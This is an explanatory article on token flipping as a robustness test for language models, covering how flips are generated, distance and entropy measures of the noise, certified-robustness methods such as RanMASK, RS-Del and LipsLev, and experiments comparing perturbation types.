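# Token flipping as a robustness test for language models: measuring the noise and judging whether meaning is preserved

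## What a token flip is and what the test assumes

Token flipping tests how robust a language model is, meaning how well its answers hold up when the input contains errors or odd wording. The tester replaces some of a text's tokens (the units in which the model reads text, often words or pieces of words) with other tokens and checks whether the model's output changes. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again, so every output depends on the exact tokens that came before.

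A token flip replaces one token in a text with another. It is a type of perturbation, which is any deliberate change to an input text. Other perturbations include deletions, typing errors and reordered words. A random flip selects the position and the replacement by chance, while an adversarial flip uses a search to find choices that harm the model's output. The word "flip" probably spread through HotFlip, a search method from 2018. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes the use of HotFlip as "flipping tokens" until the prediction changes.

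### Tokens, tokenizers and vocabularies

Language models work with units smaller than words, which can combine into any word, including new ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons not to use whole words. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so it is unclear where one ends. Second, there is no limit to the number of words. One English collection from Google contains 13 million different word forms, not counting those that occur fewer than 40 times, and a larger collection would contain more.

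A tokenizer cuts a text into these units, which it takes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new symbol, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, then "th" and "e". *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after tens of thousands of merges, most common words have become single tokens. Rare words remain split into smaller pieces. In Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes, for example, "undoubtedly" is one token and the drawn-out spelling "beeaaaach" is several.

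Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 (2019) to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). Each token has a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) uses 5847 for "cat" as a made-up example and points out that such numbers mean nothing by themselves. The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of hundreds to thousands of values, and computes with that vector.

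### The procedure

In its basic form the test has five steps.

1. Choose a flip rate p between 0 and 1, and say whether it applies to characters, words or tokens.
2. Go through the text and select each unit with probability p, independently of the others.
3. For each selected unit, draw a replacement from a stated set.
4. Run the model on the original text and on the altered text, with the same settings.
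5. Compare the two outputs.

The second step selects each token independently with a fixed probability p, so the number of flips varies. In a text of 12 tokens at p = 0.1, the expected number of flips is 1.2, but the probability that no token is flipped is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A tester who wants a fixed number of flips can instead choose pN positions at random, rounded down, where N is the number of tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses independent selection for its random flips and a fixed number of positions when comparing random flips with adversarial ones.

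Their paper also shows how much the test depends on the third step. For character flips, Chan and colleagues draw the replacement uniformly (every candidate has the same chance) from digits, letters and common punctuation. For token flips they draw it uniformly from the model's whole vocabulary, and for word flips, where a word is any string between two spaces, from the alphabetic entries of that vocabulary. A gentler variant replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet has no entry for words like "the" or "of", so a synonym test leaves them unchanged, and the share of words that change can fall well below p.

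Uniform and synonym replacement serve different purposes. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, call free replacement the simplest approach and the most effective for an attacker, but say the result very probably loses both its grammar and its meaning. Synonym replacement is meant to preserve both, with mixed success, because a word list often doesn't show which sense of a word is being used. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, give an example in which "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" becomes "What valued rock is a form of pure carbon?" The answer is still diamond, but the wording is unnatural.

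The unit matters because of re-tokenization, in which the tokenizer divides the text into tokens again after it has changed. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, so a given text has exactly one division, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains. If one letter of "undoubtedly" is mistyped, the tokenizer splits the misspelling into several fragments instead of using the familiar token. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared replacing random characters with removing whole words. They measured token-edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. At equal rates, character replacement caused four to ten times as much token-edit distance as word removal.

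Direct token flips avoid this problem if the tester feeds the altered token IDs straight into the model, which keeps the sequence the same length. A tester who can only submit text has to convert the flipped tokens back into text first, and the tokenizer may then split that text differently.

There are several ways to measure the result in the last step. Chan and colleagues let the model continue both texts and measure how many edits separate the continuations, relative to their length. Tao and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Where a task has a correct answer, the tester can count changed answers or lost correct answers, and these two counts can differ. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under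 the same perturbation, but accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. Qwen more often moved from one wrong answer to another. The paper calls the share of changed answers the "flip rate", a term that elsewhere means the share of changed units in the input.

### What uniform flips do to a sentence

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, flipped tokens uniformly to see how the internal layers of a model respond to random input, and their appendix prints one sentence at several rates. The original reads "Mint records indicate the first gold dollars were produced on May 7". At p = 0.1 it becomes:

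> Mint records indicate salivary first gold dollars were produced on May NaCl

Two of the twelve words have changed. The loss of "the" costs the sentence some grammar and hardly any content, since a reader can still make out which coins the records concern. The loss of "7" removes a fact. Anyone who asks in which month production began can still find the answer in the altered text, and anyone who asks for the day cannot. At p = 0.5 little is left:

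> Mint records Dallas actively first dollars persufors on Mayder129 18

The odd strings arise because a vocabulary holds word pieces as well as words. Many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of its token, so a piece without that space is joined to the text before it, as in "Mayder129". At p = 1.0, tokens from the original text remain only by chance.

A changed output after such a flip is hard to call an error. For the sentence at p = 0.5, most questions about the original no longer have a correct answer, and the experiment measures how strongly the model reacts to noise. Judging whether that reaction is wrong requires an assumption about the correct answer.

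### The assumption behind the test

The test assumes that the output should stay the same if the correct answer stays the same, and change if the correct answer changes. Moradi and Samwald include both conditions in their definition of robustness. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) includes only the first, defining robustness as the relative insensitivity of a model's answers to variants of the input that preserve its meaning.

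Let x be the original text, x′ the altered text, y(x) the correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. A robust model has f(x′) = y(x′). To score the model, the tester needs to know y(x′), and usually assumes it equals y(x). The altered text is a valid perturbation if the tester's assumption about y(x′) is true. If the assumption is false, a model that changes its answer correctly loses a point, and one that ignores the change gains a point. Moradi and Samwald expect character errors to preserve the meaning in most cases. For changes to whole words, they ask testers to check every altered text and either discard the unsuitable ones or correct their labels.

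Three properties of the altered text bear on validity, and they are easy to run together.

Meaning preservation is the strictest in ordinary use: the altered text says the same as the original. Roth and colleagues illustrate a failure with a translation example in which "Save me it's over 100°F" becomes "Save me it's over 102°F". The new sentence looks perfectly natural, but it states a different temperature. A model that translates it differently has so far done nothing wrong. (The model in the example did go wrong, since its German version gave the temperature as 22°C.)

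Label preservation requires only that the correct answer to the task stays the same. One of Moradi and Samwald's test questions asks which planet is known as the "red" planet, and their negated version asks which planet is *not* known by that name. If the task were to answer the question, Mars would be right for the first version and wrong for the second. But the dataset's task is to classify the type of question, and both versions ask for a planet, so the label can stay the same even though the negation reverses the meaning.

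A text is grammatical if it follows the grammar of its language. An ungrammatical text can still be clear, as in Moradi and Samwald's example "What do a barometer measure?" They expect a model to treat such a sentence like the correct one unless the task depends on subject-verb agreement. A text that keeps its meaning normally keeps its label too, but in a task about form, such as marking a pupil's grammar, an error changes the correct label even if it leaves the meaning intact.

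### One sentence, three flips

Suppose a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and one review is "The film was good." A tokenizer that keeps common words whole splits this sentence into five tokens, including the full stop. Each version below differs from the original by one flip.

| Text | Grammatical? | Same meaning? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good. | yes | (original) | positive |
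| The movie was good. | yes | yes | positive |
| The film were good. | no | yes | positive |
| The film was bad. | yes | no, reversed | negative |

All three flips have a flip count of one, a realised rate of 20% of tokens and a token-edit distance of one, so these figures alone don't distinguish three very different tests. Counting single-letter edits does not help either, because "film" needs five to become "movie" and "good" needs three to become "bad", which makes the harmless flip the largest of the three. A grammar checker would not fix the test, because it would reject "The film were good.", which is valid for this task, and accept "The film was bad."

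Whether a flip is valid also depends on the task. All three flips keep the label if the model has to say whether a text is about cinema or sport, but the second changes it if the model has to find grammatical errors.

Tokens can also change completely while the meaning stays the same. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a transformation that randomly switches letters between upper and lower case, so that "This is a string" may become "THIS Is A stRing". Both mean the same to a reader, but with modern tokenizers it is very easy to get a version that shares no token with the original. Tokens can even change without any change to the visible text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares small typing errors with changes that only move the boundaries between tokens.

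### Why image noise is easier to measure

Noise is easier to measure in images than in text, and its size is a better guide to whether the label still applies. A common greyscale format stores each pixel as a brightness between 0 and 255. A tester can add noise that changes each pixel by at most 2 and report that limit as the size of the perturbation. The limit is meaningful because brightness is a quantity, so 201 is close to 200. A person would see no difference in almost any picture with this little noise, which gives the tester good reason to keep the original label.

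Token numbers have no such order. Token 5848 is not a slightly altered version of token 5847, and it may have nothing to do with cats. A token also can't be partly flipped. A tester can add small amounts of noise to the vectors behind the tokens, but the result generally doesn't correspond to any token, so no one could type it as text. Moradi and Samwald observe that readers easily notice even small changes to text.

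A tester who flips tokens has to measure how much noise the flips add and separately judge whether the text still means the same, whereas for pictures one small number can be enough for both.

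## Formal measures of the amount of noise

### Flip rate

The simplest measure of noise is the flip rate p, but the number of flips varies from text to text. For an input of 20 tokens at p = 0.05, the expected number of flips is one. The probability of no flips is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The probability of exactly one flip is about 38%, and that of two or more is about 26%.

Unchanged inputs can distort a score. A model that answers every original text correctly and every altered text wrongly would still score about 36% in this test, because that share of the inputs is unchanged. A tester can avoid this by scoring only the texts that changed, or by reporting the realised rate, which is the number of flips in a text divided by its length.

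A 5% noise rate for characters changes much more than 5% of words, because a word stays intact only if every letter does. If each character changes independently with probability p, a word of L letters changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. At p = 5%, that is about 10% for two-letter words, 23% for five-letter words and 40% for ten-letter words. Character noise therefore changes longer words more often, and these tend to carry the content.

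The flip rate is the same whatever the replacement is.

### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give the example of "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie", which differ in the second and fourth words and so have a distance of 2. Dividing the distance by the sequence length gives the realised flip rate.

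The Levenshtein distance also works for sequences of different lengths. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Token-edit distance is the version that counts tokens. A recursive algorithm computes the distance by comparing the first units of the two sequences. If they match, it drops both and adds nothing to the total. If they differ, it tries a deletion, an insertion and a replacement, adds one for the edit, and continues with whichever leads to the lowest total. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) treats the Levenshtein distance as one of a family of edit distances that differ in the operations they permit. If only insertions and deletions are permitted, for example, replacing a word takes two edits.

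The two distances can differ greatly when the first token is deleted. The table compares five altered versions of "The film is not good", counting words in every column but one, which counts characters. Hamming distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, so the table counts a missing last position as a difference.

| Altered text | Hamming, words | Levenshtein, words | Levenshtein, characters | Verdict on the film |
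|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is not good | 1 | 1 | 5 | negative |
| The film is very good | 1 | 1 | 4 | positive |
| The film is now good | 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| film is not good | 5 | 1 | 4 | negative |
| The film is good | 2 | 1 | 4 | positive |

Removing "The" moves every later word one place to the left, so all five positions differ even though the tester made only one edit. Deleting the first token of a 500-token text would produce a Hamming distance close to 500, because only positions where two neighbouring tokens are identical would still match. The same problem can arise when the length doesn't change, since moving the first token to the end takes two edits but can change every position.

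For texts of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because one way to turn one text into the other is to replace each unit that differs. A guarantee for all texts within a Levenshtein distance of 3 therefore also covers all texts within a Hamming distance of 3.

None of the columns tracks the verdict, and the smallest change of all, from "not" to "now", reverses it.

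Levenshtein distance over tokens also depends on the tokenizer. If a one-character typing error splits a token into three new ones, the character distance is 1 and the token distance is 3 (one replacement and two insertions). A reported edit distance is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. The token-edit distances that Tao and colleagues measured show that the gap between character and token distance is large in practice.

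### Embedding distance

Hamming and Levenshtein distance give every replacement the same weight. Embedding distance weights each replacement by how far apart the embeddings of the original and new tokens are, usually measured as a straight-line distance. Embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, distinguish two ways to define the texts near an original. The continuous version includes every vector within a distance ε of the original, and almost all of these vectors correspond to no word. The discrete version includes only the vectors of actual words. A model that is robust to all the vectors is also robust to the words among them, but the reverse isn't always true. In their illustration, the model correctly handles "film", "flick" and "cinema" as replacements for "movie", but fails on a small region between them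 that contains no words. A proof that covers every vector can only use a distance too small to reach that region, so it understates how well the model handles real text.

Embedding distance can also fail to distinguish opposites. Many methods learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same ones. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that such words often lie close together, so swapping one for the other can completely reverse a text's verdict even though the embedding distance is small. Testing how well embedding similarity works as an automatic check on meaning requires human judgements.

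There is a proven link between Hamming distance and some vector representations of whole documents. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, studied methods that turn a document into a vector, φ(x), and asked how far the vector can move when someone replaces a few tokens. A method is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant C such that, for any two documents of the same length,

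‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ C · d_H(x, x′)

where the left side is the distance between the vectors and d_H is the Hamming distance. The Hölder condition raises d_H to a power between 0 and 1. It is stricter here, because a Hamming distance is a whole number and such a power never makes it larger. The paper proves bounds of these types for three common methods.

The easiest case is concatenation, which places the token vectors one after another. Each changed position adds at most D² to the squared distance, where D is the largest distance between any two token vectors. Changing s positions thus moves the document vector by at most D√s.

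TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in a document and gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. Its vector moves by at most 4mvs/T, where T is the length of the document, m is the highest count of any word in it and v is the largest weight in the dictionary. If m stays the same, doubling the length halves the bound. The third method, doc2vec, learns a vector for each document by predicting missing words. The proof shows that doc2vec is also Lipschitz continuous.

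In an experiment with film reviews, Catellier and colleagues replaced five random words in increasingly long portions of a review. As their bound predicts, the largest change in the normalized TF-IDF vector shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the text.

These results concern the vector, and a classifier that uses it can still change its answer abruptly if the original lies near a decision boundary. Stability can also be a defect, because the bound for a long review is just as small when replacing one word reverses the review's verdict. Catellier and colleagues note that a vectorizer sensitive to meaning should reflect such a change.

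### The entropy of the noise

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Random flipping involves two draws for each token. The first decides whether the token flips, and its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A flipped token is replaced by one of K equally likely tokens, which adds log₂ K bits. Each token flips with probability p, so the noise entropy per token is H(p) + p log₂ K, where H(p) is the entropy of whether the token flips.

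GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens leaves K = 50,256 replacements for any given token. At p = 0.05, the formula gives an entropy of about 1.07 bits per token, of which H(p) contributes about 0.29 and the choice of replacement about 0.78. With a list of ten replacements, the total is about 0.45 bits. The flip rate and the expected Hamming distance are the same in both tests, but the entropy differs by a factor of more than two. Over 20 tokens, the first test has the same entropy as a uniform draw from about 2.7 million texts, and the second has the same entropy as a uniform draw from about 530.

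The formula assumes that the replacement always differs from the original. If the tester draws from a list of ten tokens that includes the original, one flip in ten changes nothing, and the effective rate falls from 5% to 4.5%. If the tester draws from the whole vocabulary, the difference is negligible.

Entropy measures how varied the altered texts are, but not how badly they are damaged. Choosing among ten equally likely synonyms gives the same entropy as choosing among ten equally likely antonyms. A rule that always replaces a given word with the same other word has zero entropy even if it changes the entire text, and so does a search that always finds the same adversarial flip. Entropy is still worth reporting alongside the flip rate, because two tests with the same rate can produce very different ranges of altered texts.

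### Certificates from random masking

Once a distance is defined, one can sometimes prove that a model is robust instead of only testing it. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every text within a stated distance r of the original. The largest r for which the proof works is the certified radius. Trying every altered text is rarely feasible, because a text of 38 words with a vocabulary of 50,265 has about 1.8 trillion versions that differ from it in exactly two words.

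Many certificates for text use randomized smoothing, which runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the classifier on its own.

RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, replaces a random share of the words in each copy with a placeholder. If an attacker has changed d words, the change can affect only those copies in which at least one of the d words remains visible. For a text of h words, of which k stay visible, the probability of this is

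Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zeng and colleagues prove that the vote share of the winning answer can fall by at most βΔ. Here β is the probability that the classifier gives that answer to a masked copy of the original in which at least one of the d positions is visible. If the vote share minus βΔ is above one half, the answer keeps its majority for every text within Hamming distance d. The method estimates the vote share from 5,000 random copies, so the guarantee holds with a confidence of 95% rather than with certainty.

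In a text of 40 words with 90% masked, four words stay visible, and Δ is about 0.43 for d = 5. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to the vote share. Under that assumption, the winning answer needs about 87% of the votes for d = 5 and about 99% for d = 6, while for d = 7 even a unanimous vote is not enough. The masking rate and the length of the text therefore limit the radius regardless of the classifier.

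On AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts against any change of five words. They used the classifier RoBERTa with 90% masking, and its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. Accuracy fell more on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. It was 83.3% instead of 92.4%, with a median certified radius of two words. At 90% masking, the classifier did no better than guessing on SST-2. Zeng and colleagues explain that whether a review is positive or negative often depends on one word, such as "love", which heavy masking hides in most copies.

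The method's estimate of β can be too low. The theorem requires β for the positions that the attacker changes, but the method estimates it by averaging over random positions. An attacker will prefer the words on which the classifier relies most. When such a word is visible, the classifier gives the winning answer more often than average, so changing it can reduce the vote share by more than the estimate allows. Setting β to its maximum of 1 removes this risk, but the 40-word example then needs about 93% of the votes for a radius of five.

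### Certificates for insertions and deletions

A certificate in Hamming distance covers only replacements. It does not cover an attacker who inserts a single word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) observe in *CERT-ED*. Their earlier method, *RS-Del*, covers insertions, deletions and replacements together. It makes each noisy copy by deleting every element of the input independently with probability p_del, and then takes a vote across the copies.

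It may seem odd that deletions alone can protect against all three kinds of edit. The reason is that two texts a few edits apart share a long common subsequence, a series of elements that occurs in the same order in both. Whenever the random deletions happen to remove all the elements that differ, what remains could have come from either text. If μ is the vote share at the original, the share at any text within Levenshtein distance r is at least

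μ − 1 + p_del^r

For two classes with equal thresholds, setting this bound to one half gives a certified radius of log(1.5 − μ) / log p_del, rounded down.

Huang and colleagues tested *RS-Del* on a program that detects malicious software from a file's bytes. With *RS-Del*, the program was correct and certifiably robust to any 128 byte edits on 91% of the test files. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file.

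With a unanimous vote, the formula gives a largest possible radius of 138 at a deletion rate of 99.5% (p_del = 0.995) and 6 at a rate of 90%, where Huang and colleagues report a median of 6. The radius in this experiment therefore depends almost entirely on the deletion rate the tester chose, and the informative result is how much accuracy remains. Accuracy was 98.9% without smoothing, 96.5% at a deletion rate of 99.5% and 83.7% at 99.9%.

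*CERT-ED* applies the same idea to words in natural language. At a deletion rate of 90%, the median radius was two words for IMDB film reviews and six for LUN, a dataset for detecting unreliable news. The texts average 231 and 270 words respectively, so length is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while detecting fake news typically relies on features of the whole text.

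A radius in Hamming distance is not comparable to one in Levenshtein distance, so *CERT-ED* also counts the altered texts that each certificate covers. On SatNews, another news dataset, the deletion method covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same accuracy. However, this count gives the same weight to a typing error and a reversed verdict.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

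*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that calculates a Lipschitz constant G for the classifier itself. One character edit can reduce the winning class's lead over any other class by at most G. The certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down. With G = 1, for example, a lead of 2.7 guarantees that two edits can't change the answer. The calculation needs only one run of the classifier and no random sampling, and the guarantee is certain.

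On AG News, one classifier had an accuracy of 74.8%. LipsLev proved that it stayed correct under any single-character edit for 38.80% of the texts, and under any two edits for 13.93%. Testing every possible single-character edit by brute force showed that it stayed correct for 62.07%. The proven percentage is therefore a lower limit, because the classifier can be robust on texts for which LipsLev finds no proof.

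LipsLev works for small convolutional networks that read individual characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that current language models pose two further obstacles. First, a tokenizer merges characters before the model processes them, and no one has worked out a Lipschitz constant for that step. Second, the transformer, the standard design of language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also bases such guarantees for text on Levenshtein distance and describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

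Smoothing scales to larger models because it needs only their answers. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking from classification to document ranking. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and activate only a few of them for each token. On SST-2, standard attacks found a counterexample inside the certified region for more than 30% of the certificates from existing methods. At a 95% confidence level, sound proofs and estimates should leave only about one false certificate in twenty.

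Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to routing, meaning the choice of experts. In the two models they analysed, the noise changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens. Their remedy first certifies that the selected experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies the answer of the model restricted to that pool. This reduced the share of certificates that the attacks could break to zero in some settings but roughly doubled the running time.

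The diagnosis that routing changes caused the violations is open to doubt. Proofs for randomized smoothing treat the classifier as a black box, so a correct proof should still hold for a mixture-of-experts model that always gives the same answer to the same text, even if its routing changes between texts. Another possible explanation is the averaged value of β used by RanMASK, one of the two methods tested. Whatever the cause, the violations are a reason to attack even certified models to check whether the guarantee holds.

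### Whether any distance is safe

A certificate is useful only if the correct answer is the same throughout the region it covers. Flipping one word turns "The film is not good" into "The film is very good". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence gives both the same answer, so it must be wrong on one of them. Huang and colleagues make the same argument with "He likes cat", "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". Flipping characters instead of words does not help, since changing one letter of the first sentence gives "The film is now good".

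The argument extends to whole models. Flipping one token at a time can turn any text into any other text of the same length. If a classifier had a certified radius of at least 1 at every text, no single flip could change its answer, so it would give the same answer to all texts of that length. A model that ignores its input has the largest possible radius, so a larger radius is not always better.

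Abad Rocamora and colleagues came close to this case when they trained classifiers on SST-2 with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Under the strongest penalty, one classifier had an accuracy of 56.2% and a certified share of 55.7% at one edit. A classifier that always gives the same answer also scores 55.7% on this dataset. Nearly every correct answer came with a proof of robustness because the classifier had almost stopped responding to the text.

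Some definitions are meant to exclude reversals. Zeng and colleagues count an altered text as an adversarial example only if its correct label is unchanged, and say that people should ultimately judge whether it is. But their formula for the radius depends only on the number of changed words and the votes. The guarantee therefore also covers altered texts whose correct label has changed, for which keeping the old answer is an error. This matters more for short film reviews than for sorting news by topic, since a sports report usually remains a sports report after five words are changed.

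A fixed distance also leaves out harmless changes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare "the movie was good" with "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses a similar verdict but shares no words with it. A certificate of radius 1 or 2 for the first phrase does not cover the second. They propose defining robustness by linguistic rules instead, such as negating a sentence, and requiring the model to remain about as accurate on the sentences the rule produces, which for negation means that a robust model has to change its answer.

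The usual reply is to keep certificates but allow only listed synonyms as replacements. SAFER, a smoothing method from 2020 that Zeng and colleagues discuss, certifies a classifier against every substitution from such a list. If "very" is not listed as a synonym for "not", the certificate does not cover the counterexample above and so no longer forces an error.

The restriction makes the guarantee much narrower. With ten synonyms for each word, a text of 38 words has 70,300 versions that differ in exactly two words, compared with 1.8 trillion when the replacements can be any words. The certificate covers only replacements on the defender's list, and Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use. Some attacks use up to 50 candidates per word, others generate candidates with a language model, and others misspell words.

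The value of the certificate then depends on the quality of the synonym list. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for large language models, selects synonyms with WordNet and embedding similarity. This takes less compute than querying a language model for each replacement, but words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. If "bad" is listed as a synonym for "good", the certified region again includes texts whose meaning has been reversed.

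## Experiments with random flips at a fixed rate

Experiments with random flips measure the average case, whereas a certificate covers every text within some distance, including the worst case. The tester fixes a flip rate, generates many altered texts and records how much the model's output changes. The results depend heavily on how the tester measures the output and on the unit in which the rate is expressed.

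### Two measures that rank the same noise differently

Chan and colleagues applied six kinds of perturbation to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two of Qwen2.5 (2024), all open models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Four of the perturbations are the character, token, word and synonym replacements described earlier. Keyboard typos replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. Shuffling randomly reorders the tokens within a single stretch that contains a share p of the passage's tokens.

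The first measure, output divergence, compares what the model writes after the original text, y, with what it writes after the altered text, ŷ:

output divergence = d_L(y, ŷ) / max(|y|, |ŷ|)

Here d_L is the Levenshtein distance and |y| is the length of y. If two continuations of 20 tokens are 9 edits apart, the divergence is 0.45. Without noise the measured divergence is exactly zero, so the models' token selection adds no randomness. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so a continuation that makes the same point in other words scores as a large change. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one early change can alter everything that follows.

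The second measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), is high when the model finds a text improbable. For a text of T tokens it is

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The NLL is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. The smallest GPT-2 model has an NLL of 3.92 on the clean passages, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% per token.

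The table gives the results of Chan and colleagues for that model.

| Perturbation | Divergence, 5% | 30% | 50% | NLL, 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
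| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffling | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At a rate of 5%, character noise does the most damage by both output divergence and NLL. At 30%, it still causes the most output divergence, but token and word flips raise NLL more. At 50%, it ranks fifth of six by NLL, and its NLL value is lower than it was at 30%.

The measure of damage falls as the noise increases, probably because Chan and colleagues compute the NLL of the altered text, including the flipped tokens. Their definition allows for either the clean or the altered text, but their search for adversarial flips maximises the NLL of the altered sequence. If they scored the clean text, the measure should not fall, because adding noise before a clean text should not make it easier to predict.

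If so, the ranking follows largely from how the noise is made. No model can predict a uniform draw from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens better than chance, so each flipped token has an average NLL of at least ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. Random characters come from a set of fewer than 100 symbols, and a model that has adapted to the pattern could predict them with an NLL of about 4.6 nats each. Character noise also breaks words into fragments, which limits the rise in NLL because it is averaged per token. Suppose a word has an NLL of 4 nats as a single token, and its misspelt form splits into four fragments with NLLs of 7, 6, 5 and 5. The word's total NLL rises from 4 to 23 nats, but the average per token rises only from 4 to 5.75.

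A high NLL on a text with randomly flipped tokens doesn't by itself mean the model is flawed. Even a perfect model would assign low probability to random tokens, so its NLL would also rise with the flip rate.

Output divergence has a different bias, because character noise damages far more of the text than token noise at the same rate. Changing 30% of characters puts at least one error in 83% of five-letter words, while flipping 30% of tokens damages only that 30%. A fairer comparison would match the share of damaged words. Character noise at 5% damages about 23% of five-letter words and produces a divergence of 0.544, close to the 0.577 for token flips at 30%. Most of the apparent difference between characters and tokens at equal rates may come from the unit in which the rate is measured.

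Synonym replacement disturbs the output less than free word replacement at every rate. Preserved meaning may explain this, but so may gaps in WordNet, which cause fewer words to change than the requested rate suggests. The table doesn't show how much each contributes. The mean of 0.111 for shuffling at 5% is also less informative than it looks, because the standard deviation across passages is 0.145. The spread is probably this large because shuffling affects only one window of about six tokens, whose position varies from passage to passage.

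Comparing models by NLL raises the same problem. On clean text, the GPT-2 models have an NLL about 0.59 higher than the Qwen2.5 models. Chan and colleagues subtract this starting gap and find that flipping half the tokens raises Qwen's NLL by 1.30 nats more than GPT-2's. They caution that different tokenizers make such values hard to compare. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, three times as many as GPT-2, so the NLL of a uniformly drawn token is at least 1.1 nats higher. With half the tokens flipped, that adds about 0.55 nats to the average, or roughly 40% of the gap, even if the models are equally robust. The two families' output divergences differ by only about 0.01 under token flips.

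Chan and colleagues also compared the vectors inside the models before and after each perturbation. Character noise and typos changed them most, and shuffling changed them relatively little. But the comparison pairs vectors by position, and only token flips and shuffling keep the number of tokens constant. After a typo near the beginning, the fiftieth token may belong to a different word than it did in the original text. Part of the measured difference then comes from this misalignment.

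### How fast performance falls

Tao and colleagues asked whether different models lose performance at the same pace as noise increases. They tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector, and 18 language models from nine families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise by either replacing random characters or removing whole words, at 13 rates from 0 to 50%. All the text was in English.

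For the embedding models they used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between the human ratings and the similarity of the model's vectors. If ρ(ε) is the score at noise rate ε, the fitted curve is

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

A is the share of the score that noise can remove, and k is how quickly the score falls as noise increases. A was about 1 for all nine models, so the curves are plain exponential decays. The value of k ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for word removal and from 5.68 to 8.70 for character noise. According to these curves, a model loses half its score when 46% of the words are missing or when between 8% and 12% of the characters are wrong.

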